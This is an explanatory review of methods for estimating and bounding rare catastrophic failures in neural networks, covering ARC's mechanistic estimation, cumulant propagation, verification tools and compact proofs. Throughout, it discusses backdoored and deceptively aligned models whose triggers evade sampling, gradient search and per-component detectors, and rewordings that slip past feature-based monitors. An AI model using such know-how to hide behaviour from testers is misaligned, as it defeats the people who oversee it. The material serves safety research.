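A more serious problem arises if the worst queries don't follow the same pattern as the rest. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a trigger that makes the model fail almost every time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no such query, in which case the line fitted to its highest scores would describe only ordinary queries, even if it fitted perfectly. A million queries in deployment would include about ten with the trigger.

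### When the search misses the trigger

White-box search can do better than extrapolation if it can use the network's internals to find the trigger. Otherwise, its estimate can be close to zero even for a model that fails every time the trigger appears. ITGIS and MHIS search using gradients, which don't help when a model checks for an exact string and partial matches have no effect on its output. They then return zero, as they would for a model without a backdoor.

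A zero at least tells a careful tester that the search found nothing. An estimate based on some of the failures is more misleading because it looks like a normal result. Testers often check importance sampling with the effective sample size, which compares the weights of the samples. Over the m samples that show the failure, it is

(sum of the weights)² / (m × sum of the squared weights),

expressed as a share of m. It equals 1 if the weights are all the same and falls towards 1/m if a single sample dominates. In the example with six-digit codes, the tester finds about ten cases of 777777, all with the same weight, and gets a perfect score of 1. The estimate still leaves out 333333, which accounts for half of the true failure rate.

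Iterative Unalignment uses this measure to adjust its penalty during training. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights can't be used to tell whether the altered model covers failures that haven't appeared. They also tried a method by Dorman and colleagues that changes a reply a little at a time and favours changes that bring it closer to the event. This method used somewhat more computation than Iterative Unalignment but recorded no instances of events rarer than about one in 100,000, although all of these events had known, non-zero probabilities.

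QLD and splitting in activation space don't need to find a bad input, but they fit a distribution to activations from ordinary inputs. If a trigger moves the activations in a way that none of those inputs does, the fitted distribution contains no information about it. The methods will still return a positive number, which reflects the ordinary variation in the activations and may be unrelated to how often the trigger occurs.

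Some probabilities are easy to estimate even when no search could find an input that produces the output in question. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Importance sampling would estimate the probability of a particular hash as zero, because hashes are so hard to reverse. But someone who knows how the function scrambles its input can treat the output as random and estimate the probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶. This estimate uses the structure of the computation rather than examples, and it would be wrong if somebody had built in an exception for certain inputs.

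## Estimating average behaviour without samples

The SHA-256 estimate comes from structure alone, and ARC is looking for similar methods for neural networks. ARC's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* shows what such methods could achieve. It describes a hypothetical catastrophe detector that labels an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each true for one input in a million.

Suppose the structure of the model, the detector and the input distribution shows that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

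10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

A tester only has to estimate the three separate probabilities. Each condition should appear about once in a million inputs, so roughly a million samples per condition, or three million in total, would give only the rough size of the answer. With 100 million samples per condition, the standard error would be about 17%, and the total would still be more than a billion times smaller than the 10¹⁸ or so samples needed to see all three conditions hold at once.

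As in ARC's earlier example of 20 internal features, the estimate is only as good as the assumption of independence.

### What makes an estimate mechanistic

A mechanistic estimate of average behaviour is deduced from the structure of a computation. The example is only partly mechanistic, because the tester deduces from the structure that the factors should be multiplied, but still finds each factor by sampling.

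"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC's working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to parts of a network. For example, if two neurons' activations are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimate cannot rely on them being correlated in general.

Suppose a network reads 20 bits, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. Running it on 100 inputs gives 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would estimate it as 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it counts the 100 known outputs and keeps its original estimate of 0 for the roughly one million other inputs. If the network does always output 1, the mechanistic estimate stays badly wrong until someone gives the estimator an explanation for that behaviour.

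ARC accepts this strictness because a deceptively aligned model's unseen behaviour would differ from what its testers have seen. But an estimate can follow the rule and still be inaccurate. In an example from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a model has to choose one of ten numbers, and before any analysis one might estimate its accuracy at 10%. This estimate is mechanistic but very crude.

### The presumption of independence

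Researchers can rarely prove that two quantities in a network are independent. ARC's estimators use the presumption of independence, which means they treat the quantities as independent unless there is a known connection, and revise the estimate when someone points one out.

For example, about one in 14 numbers near a million is prime, so if we presume independence, we would estimate that two consecutive numbers are both prime about once in 190 cases. This is a reasonable first estimate, but we can correct it to zero, the true rate, by noticing that one of the two numbers is always even.

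ARC's Michael Winer uses a harder example, the share of numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. If someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds that 520 qualify, sampling would give an estimate of 52%. But if each number has even odds of qualifying, independently of the others, the 1,000 results give no information about the remaining billion numbers, and the estimate becomes 50.000002%. Mathematicians have proved that the odds are about even but not that the results are independent, though independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. An estimator may choose at random which numbers to check, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from them.

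ARC's no-coincidence principle holds that when the presumption fails badly, there must be a structural reason. A random reversible circuit, for example, shuffles the 2ᴺ possible strings of N bits. If it behaves like a random shuffle, the chance that it leaves every string where it was is 1/(2ᴺ)!, or about one in 21 trillion for four bits. Anyone who found a circuit that did this would look for a reason, such as a second half that undoes the first. ARC applies the same reasoning to a neural network whose average output is many standard deviations from the estimate that works for random networks. ARC conjectures that whenever a simple argument of this kind fails, a better one exists.

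### The matching sampling principle

ARC turned these ideas into a target that it can test. The matching sampling principle says that for every network architecture there is an estimator that does at least as well as sampling. The estimator receives the network's weights θ, an explanation π of their structure, and a compute budget equal to N runs of the network. It has to meet three requirements:

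- Its running time is at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network N times.
- Its mean squared error is at most the variance of the network's output divided by N, which is the error that N random samples would give.
- It is mechanistic.

The principle also limits the explanation to a constant multiple of θ's length. ARC writes N as 1/ε², so a smaller tolerance ε allows more time and requires more accuracy.

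An explanation could satisfy a naive version of the principle by containing the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input c, called the context, and asks for the average output at a randomly chosen c. A 100-bit context has about 10³⁰ possible values, too many for the explanation to list an answer for each. The estimator must match sampling on average over c. The principle is not yet a complete mathematical statement because the third requirement is informal, but ARC considers its sense of "mechanistic" clear enough to guide research.

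ARC supports the principle with the example of a circuit that reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple argument gives an estimate of 0.5 for the average output, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. A mechanistic estimator could find it in one of two ways, depending on the cause. If several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs and so become correlated, the explanation can describe the correlation. If only the first ten bits matter, and 502 of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1, the explanation can identify those bits and the estimator can check all the combinations itself.

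The second case also shows why ARC aims in general only to match sampling. With enough compute for 512 runs, the estimator checks half the combinations and assumes that half of the others give 1. Its standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, against 2.2 for 512 random samples. This improvement is much smaller than the gain from knowing that three rare conditions are independent. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have much more structure it can use.

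If the conjecture is true, someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the two programs' strategies, without having them play.

### Where the explanation comes from

An algorithm will use these explanations, so people don't need to understand them, and an explanation may be as long as the network itself and just as hard to read. This is also true of ARC's plans for mechanistic anomaly detection, which might use the same explanations.

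An explanation is useless if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". Every training algorithm T should have an explaining algorithm E that is given the same random choices and takes at most a constant multiple of T's time. As T adds structure to the weights, E records it. If E took exactly as long as T, explanation would double the total computation, which ARC regards as a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. Another reason to follow training is that someone could scramble the finished weights so that no practical analysis would reveal their structure.

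The estimator accepts the explanation without checking it. ARC justifies this with the example of a training algorithm that tries many random sets of weights and keeps one with an unusually high average output. The explaining algorithm can detect and record this, but it can't give a short proof of it. If the estimator had to verify such claims, ARC would allow it to run longer by a factor equal to the number of weights, which would make it impractical for large networks.

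ARC doesn't yet know what form an explanation should take. Winer's best guess is that it should be a compressed description of how the weights arose. For AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce every weight. But running that description means repeating all of the training, so an estimator would also need longer descriptions that run faster. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

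Random problems are easier because there is no learned structure to explain. ARC first estimated the probability that a random direction is within 90 degrees of each of k random vectors. If the vectors were exactly perpendicular, this probability would be 2⁻ᵏ. Random vectors are not quite perpendicular, so ARC's algorithm adds them one at a time and approximates the result with a polynomial after each step. ARC reports that the algorithm is competitive with sampling, and has since extended the approach to a wider class of problems involving products of random quantities.

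### Cumulant propagation

For neural networks, ARC's most developed method is cumulant propagation, which follows the distribution of activations from layer to layer without running any inputs through the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies it to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks that alternate between multiplying by weights and applying a simple function to each unit. The main experiments use ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

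Cumulants are summary statistics of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third order and above measure how the distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. For two quantities X and Y,

average of XY = κ(X) κ(Y) + κ(X, Y),

where κ(X) and κ(Y) are the means and κ(X, Y) is the covariance. Setting the covariance to zero gives the presumption of independence. Tracking it corrects the presumption for pairs of activations, and higher orders correct it for larger groups. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K and ignores most of the rest.

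With K = 2, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Start with the inputs. In these experiments, each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and all the covariances are zero.
2. Multiply by the weights W. If μ is the list of means and Σ the table of variances and covariances, they become Wμ and WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Apply the ReLU. The algorithm treats each unit's value as a bell curve and calculates the mean and variance that the ReLU would produce. It multiplies the covariance of units i and j by cᵢcⱼ, where cᵢ is the chance that unit i is above zero.
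4. Repeat the last two steps for each layer and return the mean of the output.

Take a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The first layer computes z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, and applies a ReLU to each, giving a₁ and a₂. The second layer computes ReLU(a₁ − a₂). Both z₁ and z₂ have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6.

A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has a mean of about 0.399σ after a ReLU. So a₁ and a₂ each have a mean of 0.399, and each variance is 0.341. Each unit is above zero half the time, so the algorithm estimates their covariance as 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. The difference a₁ − a₂ then has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382. Its standard deviation is 0.618, so the estimated output is 0.399 × 0.618 = 0.246.

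| Quantity | K = 1 | K = 2 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of a₁ and a₂ | ignored | 0.150 | 0.180 |
| Variance of a₁ − a₂ | 0.682 | 0.382 | 0.322 |
| Average output | 0.329 | 0.246 | 0.178 |

Tracking the covariance roughly halves the error, but the estimate is still 38% too high. Some of the remaining error comes from approximating the covariance. The rest arises because a₁ − a₂ doesn't follow a bell curve, since both units are off about 35% of the time and the difference is then exactly zero. Cumulants of third order and above describe how a distribution departs from a bell curve.

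Two units are a hard case for the method. In a wide random network, each unit adds up hundreds of activations, so the distribution of its value is much closer to a bell curve, and the covariances between units are small. Wu and colleagues show that the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width, or number of units per layer. This rate depends on which quantities the method tracks. If the K = 1 version tracks the means but not the average variance, for example, its error stops falling as the network gets wider.

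The computation required grows quickly with the order of the cumulants. A network of width n = 256 has about 17 million third-order cumulants per layer and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones. Wu and colleagues store the highest-order cumulants in factored form, which reduces the running time by a factor of about n without changing the answer.

### Results on wide random networks

The main theorem concerns networks of width n with a fixed number of layers and independent random weights. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε², while the factored algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n, apart from constants that depend on the depth. The result applies when the required error is at most on the order of 1/n². The proof covers polynomial activation functions but not the ReLU, though Wu and colleagues expect it to extend to other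 activation functions.

The algorithm reads the weights of one network and estimates that network's average output over random inputs. Much of the earlier theory of wide networks instead fixes an input and averages over all possible weights, which gives no information about any individual network.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks up to 256 units wide and compared its answers with averages over about 17 billion samples. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the factored algorithms outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling once they included fourth-order cumulants. Spreading the sampled inputs evenly, a standard refinement, improved sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

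These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In the current code, operations that add little to the count take up most of the running time. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this.

The losses at eight layers reflect how errors build up with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. If so, doubling the depth multiplies the bound on a third-order estimate's error by eight, and doubling the width divides it by eight. Sampling's accuracy doesn't depend on depth in this way.

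### Rare events and training without samples

To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a threshold that outputs 1 if a unit's value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding 3.

For an event of probability p, N random samples give a relative error of about 1/√(pN). When p is below 1/N, this exceeds 100%, so guessing zero would be more accurate. The third-order algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples, for which 1/N is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, its relative error was under 30%, while sampling's would be about 1,000%. It remained more accurate than sampling and three other baselines until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N.

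This is an advantage over sampling in the tail, but the event tested was a favourable one. In these random networks, the output exceeds 3 through the combined effect of many small contributions, which cumulants describe well, rather than through a trigger that someone built in.

The estimates also have gradients, so developers can use them for training. Wu and colleagues trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, both with four hidden layers, by lowering the estimated difference between their outputs. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation per step. They suggest that the guarantees weaken as training makes the student less random. The networks were also very narrow, and the method works best on wide ones.

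ARC is interested in such training because, like training against quadratic logit decomposition, it could make a rare disaster less likely even without an example of one.

### ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, launched a competition to improve on these algorithms. Entrants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate the average value of each unit in the last layer within a fixed compute budget. They can use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

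The Phase 1 results did not support this. The networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best-performing methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, which the entrant jamesrahenry compiled in August with help from a language model, collects the published evidence. One team found that the advantage of ARC's third-order method over sampling fell from 46 times at four layers to 1.3 times at 32, where the method also became unstable. It also found that errors in the estimated means pass through later layers almost undiminished, so they accumulate with depth.

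Several of the best documented entries used the fact that doubling the input to these networks doubles the output. An entrant can therefore average over the input's length exactly and needs to test only different directions. These entries tested about 66,000 evenly spread directions instead of random ones, which reduced the error by a factor of two to three in one team's tests. Like ordinary sampling, this method infers the average from the inputs tested.

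In an update, jamesrahenry (2026) describes a new mechanistic estimator from Team Puffi. At 32 layers, its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method and 48% lower than the fourth-order method's. It was still about eight times higher than the error from evenly spread directions on the same networks. The census covers only published methods, and one entrant counted 864 submissions that scored better than his own, nearly all undocumented.

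The shape of the network explains much of this result. A contestant's post, *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, compares an analytic method with matched sampling across widths and depths. The table gives some of the ratios of the analytic method's error to the sampling error, so a number below 1 means the analytic method was more accurate.

| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
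|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

At the Phase 1 size, the methods were about equal. A sampler with further refinements would therefore be expected to win.

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep so that mechanistic methods would be more competitive. Submissions close on 17 October 2026, and the final ranking will use networks that no entrant has seen. *Everything we tried*, posted by the entrant 504aldo on 10 September, describes a cumulant method that was then tenth on the public leaderboard. By 504aldo's measurements, it beat sampling by a factor of about 200. ARC's own third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the permitted computation. 504aldo reduced the computation by compressing the contributions of earlier layers,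 and halved the error by approximating part of the fourth-order cumulants as a multiple of the covariances. Nobody has explained why that approximation works. A language model wrote all of the code, which ARC explicitly allows.

The evidence so far suggests that mechanistic estimation outperforms simple sampling when a random network is wide enough for its depth, and that good samplers do better when it isn't. Large language models are far wider than they are deep, so their depth may be less of an obstacle than their weights being trained rather than random.

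### From random weights to learned ones

The guarantees for cumulant propagation are averages over random weights, so they allow large errors on a few unusual networks, and a trained network is unusual by design. Training can also create relationships that low-order cumulants miss. Suppose a and b are independent random bits, and c is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Each pair of bits is independent, so all the covariances are zero. A method that tracks only means and covariances would estimate a one in eight chance that all three bits are 1, but they can never all be 1. A hidden check for a trigger could combine many more than three bits.

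ARC's first serious attempt at learned weights uses a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer's weights stay random, and gradient descent trains only the second layer's. Because the important cumulants may now be of high order, ARC writes the value that enters the final activation function as a polynomial in the inputs. The explanation contains the polynomial's coefficients, which an algorithm could learn alongside gradient descent. The estimator must then sum an infinite series of combinations of these coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input, brute force can do this within the time allowed. Otherwise, the estimator needs a way to identify the terms small enough to ignore.

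ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on this series in 2025 and warned that the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues still listed learned MLPs as a key challenge. They suggest treating trained weights as a structured part selected by training plus a random part that existing methods could handle. ARC says good white-box estimates are hard to design even for tiny trained models.

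Language models also differ from these networks in design, because they contain components that an MLP lacks and reuse the same weights for each new token. ARC expects even random networks that reuse their weights at every step to be much harder to handle than random MLPs, because reuse lets complicated structure arise more easily. It thinks solving that case might be major progress towards the full principle.

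Real inputs raise a further problem because nobody has a formula for the text that users will type. An estimator needs data to learn, for example, how often people ask for homework help. ARC would let it learn about the inputs from samples, because nothing has shaped the world's data to look good to testers, as training may have shaped a model. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance and an unknown mean. The estimator can infer the mean from samples and use the resulting curve to calculate the network's average output, which is more accurate than averaging the outputs for the same samples. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on realistic versions of this problem. The argument for using samples would also need to change where attackers choose inputs to cause failures.

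A tail probability also depends on the catastrophe detector. In ARC's formulation, the estimator has to find the average of a single function that combines the model and the detector. If the detector were built from several language models that investigate each output at length, as ARC suggests, a mechanistic estimate would have to cover their computations too.

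## Proven bounds and the limits of inspecting weights

A proven upper bound on a failure rate can be too high but never too low, whereas an estimate can be wrong in either direction. If someone proves that a model fails on at most one input in a million, that limit holds even if the failures come from inputs nobody has tried. The drawback is slack, the gap between the bound and the true rate.

### Interval bounds

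Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to prove a bound on a network's output. It takes a range of inputs instead of a single input and works out the lowest and highest value each number could have at each step of the network's computation.

Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU, as before, replaces negative numbers with zero. The program proceeds as follows.

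1. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1.
2. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) therefore each lie between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum lies between 0 and 2.

This proves that y is at most 2. But whenever one of the two terms is positive, the other is zero, so y equals the absolute value of x and its true maximum is 1. The bound is loose because the program keeps a separate range for each number and ignores how they are related. If a failure means an output above 1.5, this method can't rule out a failure, even though none can happen.

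Slack also compounds across layers. Suppose each layer computes 2 × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) − 1 and passes the result to the next. If the input is between −1 and 1, the true output stays in that range however many layers there are. But the bound calculation overestimates the first layer's output range, so each later layer starts from a range that is already too wide and widens it further.

| Layers | True maximum | Proven maximum |
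|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 2,047 |

One remedy is to split the range into two cases, x from −1 to 0 and x from 0 to 1. The program then gets the correct maximum of 1 in each. But a network with m units that can each be on or off may need up to 2ᵐ cases, which for 300 units is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Another remedy is to bound each unit by a straight line instead of a number. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two terms gives (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1. This bound is exact because both lines are written in terms of x, so x cancels. In larger networks the terms seldom cancel so neatly, so the best tools combine line bounds with splitting.

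### Certified image classifiers

Researchers compare these tools at an annual competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A typical property is that a classifier of handwritten digits keeps the same label when no pixel of one particular image changes by more than a small amount ε. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and scores zero if it runs out of time. The winner in 2025, α,β-CROWN, uses line bounds and splitting.

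The 2025 competition had 25 sets of problems, including one named after VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. A tool that enters a set doesn't necessarily solve the problems in it. However large the network, a robustness proof for one image applies only to slightly altered copies of that image. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

Randomised smoothing avoids following ranges through the layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used it in 2019 to certify image classifiers. The method adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the most common label has a probability of at least p, which must be above one half, then no change to the image shorter than

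σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the certified distance is 1.16. On a small colour picture with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of that length spread evenly would move each value by about 0.02, or five steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

Randomized smoothing only runs the network, so its bound does not loosen as the network gets deeper, but white-box access does not improve it either. The tester has to sample noisy copies of an image to estimate p, the probability that a copy gets the most common label. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the 3/N rule puts p at 99.7% or more and the certified distance at about 2.7σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If 100,000 copies all agree, the distance rises only to 4.0σ. The certificate covers one image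 and its near neighbours, with 95% confidence, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

### Certificates for language models

A language model that samples its replies has some chance of giving a harmful answer to almost any prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) proves lower bounds on this chance for one fixed prompt. All possible replies form a tree, with a branch for each next token, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its path. A program searches the tree for harmful replies and adds up their probabilities, and this total can't exceed the true probability of harm. The program uses a steering vector to decide which branches to explore. A poor vector would slow the search and leave the bound lower than it could be, but it couldn't make the bound false.

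The table gives some results for harmful requests, with a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens and sampling limited to the ten most likely tokens at each step. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The two models received different prompts, so the table can't be used to compare them.

| Model and temperature | Proven lower bound | Upper limit from ordinary sampling (95% confidence) |
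|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 0.2 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 1.0 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |
| Phi-4, 0.4 | 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴ | 26.4% |
| Phi-4, 1.0 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 26.4% |

The upper limits are high partly because 1,000 tokens are enough for very few complete replies, about a dozen for Phi-4. These tests counted a reply as harmful if it contained any word from a short list, so a harmless reply could be counted as harmful.

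A positive lower bound proves that a failure can happen, but a developer who wants to release a model needs a proven upper bound. The same tree could supply one in principle. If finished harmless replies account for 30% of the probability, harm can't exceed 70%. But to prove that harm is below one in a million, a program would have to check replies that together make up 99.9999% of the probability. If the most likely token has a 90% chance at each of 128 steps, the most likely reply has a probability of only about one in 700,000.

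*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves upper bounds on a different quantity, which is how far the output of a stand-in for part of a language model can be from the output of the part it replaces. Researchers often interpret a model through such a stand-in, for example a sparse autoencoder, or a transcoder, which imitates one block of the model using readable features.

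When one word of a sentence was replaced with a synonym, only about 8 or 9 of the 20 strongest autoencoder features stayed the same in the worst layer of GPT-2, an overlap of 0.27. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, about two stayed the same. Someone who relied on these features to detect dangerous requests could miss one that had merely been reworded.

For each layer, the certificate covers a continuous region around the activations produced by a sentence and its altered versions. It guarantees that, within this region, no activation in the stand-in's output differs from the original by more than δ. For GPT-2's first layer, the proven δ for the autoencoder was below 1, about as much as the model's own activations moved under the same changes of wording. The proven δ was larger in later layers, and attacks found large differences there too, so looseness in the proof doesn't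 fully explain the increase. When Ladner and Althoff trained the layer-6 autoencoder to make the proven δ small, it shrank by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proven to survive the rewording. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token for 21% of the one-word substitutions.

Each proof covers a single layer. The region it covers is based on observed activations, because current verifiers can't trace a set of inputs through all of GPT-2 without the ranges becoming too wide to use. The plan is to verify each block separately and then show that every possible output of one block lies within the region verified for the next. At layer 6, the verified region is still about five times too small for that. Even a complete chain of proofs would show only that the stand-ins are faithful to the model, not that the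 model behaves well.

### Compact proofs

An explanation of how a network works can shorten a proof about its performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 tiny transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. With only about 16.8 million possible inputs, they could check every one and compare the result with shorter proofs. The proofs are about the share of all possible inputs that the model answers correctly, with each input counted equally.

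These models give about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and then copy whatever they attend to most. A proof can therefore replace many inputs with a few representative hard cases. One proof, for example, checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model answers all the cases related to a given sequence correctly, it must also answer that sequence correctly. Shorter proofs use more of this explanation of how the models work and assume the worst case for whatever it leaves out.

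| Proof | Proven accuracy | Implied upper bound on the failure rate | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 0.08% | 140 trillion |
| At most three distinct numbers | 95.3% | 4.7% | 34 million |
| Shorter proof | 70.2% | 29.8% | 2 million |
| Shorter proof, without separating the shared part | 34.9% | 65.1% | 2 million |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and it uses the network's internals to bound the failure rate over the whole distribution. But the bound is nearly 60 times the true rate. About 64 random tests without an error would give the same upper limit with 95% confidence, and a model this accurate would usually pass all of them.

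The last two rows differ in how they handle the problem from the ReLU example. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of −10y + (10y + z), where y is 0 or 1 and z lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Minimising each part separately sets y to 1 in the first and 0 in the second, which gives −10.1. Moving the shared term 10y into the first part before minimising gives the true minimum, −0.1. Gross and colleagues used this kind of rearrangement to double the proven accuracy without making the proof much longer.

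The method only works where someone knows which terms belong together. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of four matrices that the model multiplies together, the true error stayed small, but the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger and the bound became trivial. A worst-case bound has to allow for small errors all pointing the same way, in which case ten thousand errors of 0.001 total 10. If the errors are independent, they typically total about 0.1. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to accumulate in a network. They suggest accepting typical-case arguments instead, as ARC's estimators do, but this would give an estimate rather than a proof.

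*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the compact proofs method as a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A wrong explanation makes the bound looser but can't make it false. ARC's estimators lack this safeguard because they rely on the explanation being correct.

Later work extended compact proofs to transformers that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic) and other group operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), these proofs gave useful bounds, and more detailed explanations gave better ones. Compact proofs are hard to extend to larger models mainly because people still write them by hand. Hadad, Katz and Bassan automate a related task in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). Their method finds circuits, the parts of a network responsible for particular behaviours, with provable guarantees.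 Ladner and Althoff describe that work as limited to vision models.

### The argument for white-box bounds

None of these results bounds how often a large language model will fail in use. The case for expecting white-box access to make this possible rests on four premises:

1. A model's weights and inputs determine its failures.
2. Systematic failures leave structure in the weights.
3. Developers can find that structure at a tolerable cost.
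4. Developers can specify the failure and the range of inputs.

A network is a fixed calculation, so it is nearly true by definition that its weights, its input and any random draws determine its output. For an agent that uses tools, the input includes every web page and file it reads. Rounding can differ slightly between computers, so Gross and colleagues treat the gap between computer arithmetic and exact arithmetic separately. Knowing the calculation doesn't make a failure easy to find, just as knowing how SHA-256 works doesn't let anyone reverse it.

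There is also a general argument that systematic failures leave structure. Winer, of ARC, points out that any strange property of a model lowers its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces its weights. Suppose only one possible network in 2¹⁰⁰ has some odd behaviour. A program can then specify the network by describing the behaviour and giving the network's position in the list of networks that have it. If the behaviour has a short description, this takes about 100 fewer bits than giving the network's position among all networks. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, however, so the argument doesn't provide a practical way to detect the behaviour.

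The structure may also be invisible in any single part of the network. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give an example found by Thomas Read. One formula reads four bits and outputs

x₃ AND x₄.

A second outputs

(((x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂)) AND x₂) OR (x₄ AND x₃)) AND x₃.

The two disagree only on the input 1110. The same pattern extends to any number of bits, and with 30 bits the formulas disagree on one input in about a billion. Yet every AND and OR in the longer formula receives each combination of its inputs at least one time in eight, so a detector that watched them one at a time would see nothing unusual. Rewriting the second formula as

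(x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₃ AND x₄)

exposes the extra condition. The structure was there all along, but finding it meant reorganising the computation, and nobody knows how to do that for a large network in general.

### ARC's game between attacker and defender

Christiano and colleagues studied the cost of finding hidden behaviour with a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs, D, and an original function f.
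2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which must disagree with f on x* but may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs in total.
4. With even odds, the defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender can read the function's full description. Like the detectors in mechanistic anomaly detection, it has to judge a particular input rather than the whole function.

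The defender can win the game because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and call either one the original, so there would be no way to distinguish inserting a backdoor from removing one.

How well a defender with unlimited computing time can do depends on the VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class of functions contains every possible pattern of answers. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of weights, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. The defender's best chance of winning is about

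1 − constant × d × ε,

or one half, if that is larger. The defender can therefore win almost every time when ε is much smaller than 1/d, and only then.

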